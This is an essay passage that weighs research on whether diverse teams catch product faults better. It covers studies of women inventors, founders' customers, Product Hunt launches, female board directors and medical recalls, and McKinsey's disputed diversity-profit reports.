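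An experiment at the London School of Economics (LSE) tested whether the format of a group changes the effect of its make-up. In *Effects of team diversity on individual performance and voice*, Contreras Silva, Orsini and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned master's students on a compulsory research course to teams of four within larger seminar groups. *Do diverse teams work better?*, a 2026 article by the researchers, describes two cohorts of about 180 students, split into seminars of about 16. Every week for a term, the small teams agreed on answers to research problems in private and then defended them in the seminar.

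Students in seminars with a larger share of women were more likely to earn top marks in their dissertation and degree. Women who were native English speakers accounted for most of this benefit. In the small teams, non-native speakers were more likely to feel that others listened to them when women made up a larger share of the team. The researchers suggest that small, stable teams give people working in a second language more opportunity to speak.

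These results are more about having women in a group than about diversity. About 80% of the students were women, so adding women usually made a group less mixed. The Blau index, a measure of diversity, falls from 0.32 for a group that is 80% women to 0.18 for one that is 90% women. Students were also marked individually, partly on work they did alone, so the marks don't show which teams gave better answers.

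The finding about being heard is still useful, because a team member who reports a fault needs colleagues to listen, and a small meeting may be a better place to raise it than a large review. But students who felt heard may not have influenced the answer. The experiment would be better evidence about fault-finding if researchers had recorded whose suggestions were correct and whether the team adopted them.

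### Measuring whether a team finds a fault

None of these experiments asked a group to work on a product that performed badly for people like some of its members. In the jury and murder-mystery experiments, everyone received the relevant facts, and success depended on discussing them carefully. A product team faces a different problem if one member has seen a camera fail on her own skin and the others have seen it work. The most comparable result is that Black jurors raised more than twice as many new issues about race as jurors on all-white juries (0.80 each compared with 0.35). Sommers counted these issues but didn't judge whether they improved the decision.

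The experiments do support another possible benefit of mixed teams, which is that white engineers may check evidence more carefully when they work with Black colleagues. A mixed team could then be more likely to test a product separately on each group and interpret the results correctly, even if nobody on the team has experienced the fault. This would also help with rare faults that personal experience is unlikely to reveal. It is still a guess, because jurors who spend an hour on a racially sensitive case have more reason to be careful than engineers who review products every week.

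Researchers could test both possibilities with a small change to these experiments. They could give randomly assigned teams a working prototype, test results and an hour to decide whether to release it. The prototype would have a fault that affected one group of people. In one version, members of that group could discover the fault by trying the product, and in another it would appear only in a table of error rates. The researchers would record who noticed the fault, who mentioned it and whether the team delayed the release. Other teams would get a prototype without the fault, so the researchers could count false alarms.

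Mixed teams should do better mainly in the first version if members' own experience is what helps, but in both versions if the presence of different colleagues makes everyone more careful. Detecting an increase from 40% to 60% in the share of teams that catch the fault would take about 97 teams of each kind, more than six times as many as Sommers had. Huber and Holzmeister's team ran 166 markets, so an experiment of roughly this size is feasible.

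## Patents, product launches, recalls and company profits

Records of commercial products are messier than experiments, but they cover things that companies made, and some name the people responsible. In a 2021 study in *Science*, Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson used US patent records to test whether women who invent medical products are more likely to invent for women. The study helps show whether representation changes which problems people choose to solve, but is less useful for judging whether a mixed team makes fewer mistakes.

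### Women inventors and women's health

The study covered 441,504 medical patents from 1976 to 2010, according to Koning's article in The Conversation, *Too few women get to invent*. An earlier version of the study, *Female Inventors and Inventions* by Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2019), describes most clearly how inventors' sex was coded. They inferred it from an inventor's first name only if at least 95% of the entries for that name in their reference lists were of one sex. This gave them the sex of every inventor on 80% of the patents.

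To classify patents by who would benefit, the researchers ran the opening text of each one through the Medical Text Indexer, software from the US National Library of Medicine that assigns subject headings to medical writing. They counted a patent as female-focused if it got the heading "Female", which covers female organs, diseases and bodily processes. The headings show what a patent is about, not exactly who gains from it. A heart valve for small hearts might help mostly women without mentioning them, and a patent on menopause may never become a product.

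All-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health, according to IESE Business School's *Patently underrepresented* (2021). Koning estimates that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced 6,500, or 12%, more female-focused inventions. That implies about 54,000 such patents in the data, or one in eight. If all-male teams were close to that average, about 12% of their patents focused on women's health, compared with about 16% for all-female teams, a difference of about four percentage points.

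Differences in the diseases women and men work on explain at most about a third of the link between inventors' sex and whether their patents are about women. Koning and colleagues tested this in the 2019 version by comparing patents within narrower and narrower groups of diseases. They needed to check whether women's patents were more often about women only because more women worked in fields such as gynaecology, where a man in the same job would have invented the same things. The narrowest of their 1,571 categories separated atrial fibrillation from atrial flutter, two disorders of heart rhythm. The rest of the link arose because women were more likely than men working on the same disease to address the needs of female patients.

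When the researchers pooled all the patents without adjusting for the type of technology, the link reversed, because women were less common in surgery and instruments, where their presence made the most difference. The adjusted figure is the more informative of the two.

Demand could also explain the link, for instance if growing interest in a women's disease led companies both to hire women and to file more patents. The researchers used surgical patents to gauge demand for new drugs, because the share of women leading surgical inventions had hardly changed since the 1970s. Adjusting for this demand barely changed the estimate for drugs. They still make no direct causal claim, because the number of female inventors had not changed at random. A company that already specialises in women's health may attract more women, and neither adjustment fully rules this out.

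Whether women lead the team also seems to matter. Teams with a woman as lead inventor were 27% more likely than all-male teams to produce a female-focused patent, and teams with women only in other positions were 14% more likely. A later analysis, *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2020), found that research areas with more female inventors produced more female-focused patents only when women led the teams. A company that adds women in junior posts may therefore see little change in what it makes.

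Koning reports that female inventors are more likely to test whether an invention affects men and women differently, for example whether a drug has more side effects in women. Testing by group in this way could reveal a fault that no one on the team had experienced. He gives no figure for the difference in the article, so it is hard to say how much it would help.

This does not mean that mixed teams produce better patents in general. Bar and Zhang compared patents by how often later patents cited them and whether their owners paid to renew them. They found no significant differences between men and women who invented alone, but mixed teams led by men did slightly worse than all-male teams. Citations and renewals measure influence and commercial value, so they would not reflect how well a product served a neglected group if it sold modestly.

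### Founders and their customers

The same pattern appears outside medicine. Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2025) found that innovators tend to create products for people of their own sex, age and social background. The *American Economic Review* accepted their paper, *Social push and the direction of innovation*, in October 2025. The table gives the results for sex from the paper's 2023 version. For packaged goods, such as groceries and toiletries, women's share means the share of sales to households headed by a woman.

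| Products | Comparison | Women's average share | Difference in women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps from start-ups | All-female and all-male founders | 54% of time spent | +9.2 points |
| Packaged goods from start-ups | All-female and all-male founders | 26% of sales | +4.7 points |
| Packaged goods from companies with patents | All-female and all-male inventors | 27% of sales | +2.7 points |
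| All US industries | Female and male patent inventors | 57% of sales | +2.2 points |

The third result is the least certain and the only one that would not pass the usual 5% test of significance. The difference for apps was almost as large within narrow categories, so it doesn't arise just because women and men start different kinds of app companies.

A product can have mostly female users without working better for women. Einiö and colleagues found that the difference in female share of use between apps founded by women and those founded by men came mainly from specialised apps, where women accounted for over 90% or under 10% of use. The difference therefore seems to reflect founders' choice of market more than their success in making a general product, such as a camera, work equally well for everyone. The evidence that apps founded by women attracted more use by women in absolute terms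 was also imprecise, so part of their higher female share could come from men using them less.

Founders might also serve people like themselves because they expect to profit from it. To separate this motive from the effect of social experience, Einiö and colleagues used a natural experiment, in which circumstances vary almost as if at random. They followed 51,186 Finnish students who later became entrepreneurs, and compared different years' intakes to the same programme at the same school. The share of women in an intake varies partly by chance, and did not predict students' earlier circumstances, such as their parents' income.

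Male founders who had studied with more women later chose industries that sold slightly more to women. An increase of 34 percentage points in the share of female classmates raised women's share of sales in the industry they chose by 0.64 points. These men didn't earn more as a result, which counts against a financial motive. The effect wasn't significant for female founders or for all founders together. The researchers suggest that men have more to learn from female classmates than women do. That is plausible, and they found a similar pattern for income, where founders from richer families responded to poorer classmates but founders from poorer families didn't respond to richer ones. Still, the gender result deserves more caution than it would if it had appeared in the whole sample.

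*Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality* (2025) uses the Finnish data to estimate that differences in classmates explain about a quarter of people's tendency to invent for their own sex. That share comes from an economic model, so it is less certain than the comparison between classes. The result supports mixing people but complicates the argument for representation. If a man can learn what women need by studying with them, colleagues outside a group can learn some of what advocates attribute to belonging to it.

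### A launch audience that was 90% male

Early users also affect which products survive. *Sampling Bias in Entrepreneurial Experiments* (Cao, Koning and Nanda, 2024) examines Product Hunt, a website where technology enthusiasts try start-ups' new products and vote on them. About nine in ten of its users are men.

The researchers collected 5,742 product launches from 2016 to 2018 and used software to score whether the words in each description were closer in meaning to "she", "woman" and "female" or to "he", "man" and "male". An app that helps pregnant passengers ask for a seat scored near the female end, and a bib for catching beard clippings scored near the male end. Such scores can reflect stereotypes, but women were relatively more likely than men to vote for products with a high female score, even after the researchers adjusted for each voter's habits and each product's general appeal.

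In the six months before launch, website visits grew at a similar rate for the quarter of products with the highest female scores and for the rest. In the year after launch, these female-focused products had about 45% fewer visits than gender-neutral ones, after adjusting for earlier traffic. Cao and colleagues appear to have taken this percentage directly from a logarithmic estimate. If so, the true shortfall is closer to 36%. The most male-focused products had no such shortfall, so appealing mainly to one sex doesn't explain it on its own.

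Products for women could differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure, so the researchers looked for something that changed the audience without changing the products. Product Hunt emails a newsletter each morning, mostly about products that launched earlier. When it featured something aimed at women, more women visited the site. The start-ups launching that day had already submitted their products and couldn't have known what the newsletter would contain. The penalty for products aimed at women was smaller on days when the newsletter was more female-focused. The researchers estimate that it disappeared when the newsletter was about two thirds of the way from the most male-focused to the most female-focused.

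The same thing happened among all-male teams. In this rare case, the builders were all men and only the makeup of the early audience changed, and that made a large difference. A company that tests mainly on men may therefore misjudge a product for women, regardless of who built it.

Part of the effect may be publicity, because women who like a product tell other women about it. Cao and colleagues also think that founders and investors draw the wrong conclusion from a weak launch. Even a founder who knows the audience is mostly male can learn little from the few women in it. If half of all women would like a product, an estimate from a sample of ten women will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, compared with 7 points for a sample of 50.

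Their evidence on investors agrees in direction, but the estimated effect is hard to believe. They estimate that on days with the most male-focused newsletter, a moderate increase in a product's female score cut its chance of later raising venture capital by 4.6 percentage points. Only 3.4% of the start-ups raised any after launch, so the typical product's chance could not have fallen that far. The estimate probably extends a straight-line relationship beyond the range where it holds.

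Men on Product Hunt were mostly passing over products they didn't need, not missing faults, but the same arithmetic applies to faults. Suppose a fitness tracker fails for 5% of women and no men. If 100 people test it, the chance that at least one of them has the problem is 40% with ten women in the group and 92% with 50. Recruiting different testers is also much quicker than recruiting a different engineering team.

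### Female directors and medical recalls

Companies sometimes know about a fault for months before acting on it, as happened with the pulse oximeter. Wowak, Ball and colleagues (2021) studied that delay in *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*. They examined 4,271 recalls between 2002 and 2013 by 92 listed American makers of medicines, medical devices and similar products, and compared them with the share of women on each company's board.

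The researchers compared each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies can't explain the results. They also adjusted for sales, number of products, research spending and previous recalls. When the share of women on a board rose by one standard deviation, the company recalled products with the most dangerous defects 16 days sooner, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study. The company also made 30% more recalls for minor defects, or about three more over the whole period.

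Speed is the easier result to interpret. The researchers counted the days from when a company learned of a defect to when it started the recall, so a shorter time means a quicker response to a known danger. University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows* reports that boards with women started recalls 28 days sooner than all-male boards, a reduction of 35%, which implies about 52 days instead of 80. But the researchers' own article, *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety* (Post, Ketchen and colleagues, 2020), reports that one woman on the board made no difference to these recalls and that the improvement began with two. This fits the theory that a lone member of a minority has trouble changing a group's decision, though boards with two women may also differ in other ways from boards with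 one.

An increase in recalls could mean that a company is acting on a larger share of its defects or that it has more of them. Suppose a company has 20 minor defects and issues recalls for ten. If recalls rise to 13, it could be acting on 65% of the same 20 defects, or still acting on half but have 26. Wowak and colleagues favour the first explanation, that boards with more women follow the rules more closely, because a company can more easily avoid a recall when the defect is minor. The faster response to serious defects makes that explanation more likely, but confirming it would require an independent count of defects, including those that never led to a recall.

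The direction of cause is also uncertain. A company recovering from a safety scandal might appoint women and reform its recall procedures at the same time. The researchers ran several checks for such problems, including tests for reverse causation. These checks make the problems less likely but can't substitute for random appointment.

Directors oversee the company and its managers rather than working on a product team, and they don't usually design devices or test them on patients. Any influence they had on recalls probably came through the priorities they set. Post, one of the researchers, suggests in Lehigh University's *A lifesaving reason to have more women on boards* that boards with more women might encourage stricter compliance and respond more to customers at risk. The study sorted defects by severity, not by whom they harmed, so it can't show whether women directors acted faster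 when the patients were women.

### McKinsey's claims about profit

The most influential claim from company data comes from the consultancy McKinsey, whose reports in 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2023 linked the racial and ethnic diversity of companies' executives to higher profit. The 2023 report covered 1,265 companies in 23 countries, according to *Ovatko vastuullisuuden tutkijat vastuullisia omasta tutkimuksestaan?* (2024), a set of Finnish slides on responsible research from Aalto University. The critique *Discernment matters even more* (2024) quotes McKinsey's statement in that report that the business case for diversity was "the strongest it has been since we've been tracking".

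Jeremiah Green and John Hand, two American accounting professors, tried to reproduce the earlier reports' results. According to City Journal, McKinsey would not share its data, so Green and Hand built their own dataset from the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, at the end of 2019. They used McKinsey's measure of diversity, which is highest when executives are spread evenly across racial and ethnic groups. In *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited* (2024), they found no statistically significant link between executive diversity and profit margin or other measures such as sales growth and shareholder returns.

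This was not an exact replication. Green said in Legal Insurrection's *Study Challenges Claim That Business Benefits From “Diversity”* (2024) that McKinsey's use of companies from many countries, or a different way of classifying executives by ethnicity, might explain the disagreement. He and Hand had also tried other definitions of diversity and other tests without getting results like McKinsey's. These results don't prove that the true link is zero. A sample of 500 companies has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.13, so it could easily miss a smaller one, and the average correlation for demographic diversity across studies of teams is far smaller.

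McKinsey appears not to have published a detailed reply. It did not answer The College Fix's request for comment for *Academic paper challenges widely cited McKinsey studies claiming DEI helps businesses*. Until McKinsey releases the data, nobody outside it can say whether its results are wrong or apply only to the companies it chose. Results that others can't check deserve less weight, especially when they conflict with a test on public data.

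### Which came first

Even if other researchers could reproduce the link between diversity and profit, profit might be the cause. Green and Hand object that McKinsey tested the link in the wrong order, by comparing the make-up of an executive team with the company's profits in earlier years. A profitable company can pay for wider recruitment, and good candidates have more reason to join it.

Suppose that half of all companies are highly profitable and that diversity has no effect on profit. If 30% of the profitable companies and 20% of the others build a diverse executive team, then 60% of the companies with diverse teams will be highly profitable, compared with 47% of the rest. A consultant who saw only those two figures might conclude that diversity had raised profits.

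According to City Journal, McKinsey's 2018 report conceded that financial success may make it easier to pursue diversity. Vivian Hunt, who co-authored McKinsey's first three diversity reports, was less careful in public. Hand and Green (2021) quote her in *Does Diversity Deliver Better Firm Financial Performance?* as saying that diverse leadership was "driving real business results".

Green, Hand and Bermiss ran a better test, measuring diversity first and profit afterwards, in a study that Chicago Booth described. They recorded the race and ethnicity of S&P 500 executives in five years between 2011 and 2022 and checked whether nine measures of diversity predicted six measures of performance in the following financial year. They found no reliable link. With 54 combinations, chance alone would produce about three significant results at the usual 5% level, so one or two positive findings would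 have meant little. Measuring diversity first doesn't rule out other causes, since a company that has done well for years may both recruit widely and keep doing well.

### Profit and faults that fall on one group

Profit would be a poor measure of these faults even if the timing were right. Suppose 13% of a phone company's customers are Black and a badly tuned camera drives away 2% of them. The company would lose about a quarter of 1% of its sales, and a shift in exchange rates or a rival's new model could easily have a larger effect. A team that prevented the fault would help the company's Black customers, but the benefit would be unlikely to show up in a study of company profits.

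In some of the most serious cases, the product harms someone other than the buyer. A hospital buys the pulse oximeter that misses a patient's low oxygen, and a police force buys the software that falsely matches a stranger's face. The maker might lose no sales unless the buyer learns of the fault and cares about it. It could even gain by skipping the tests that would have found the problem and shipping sooner.
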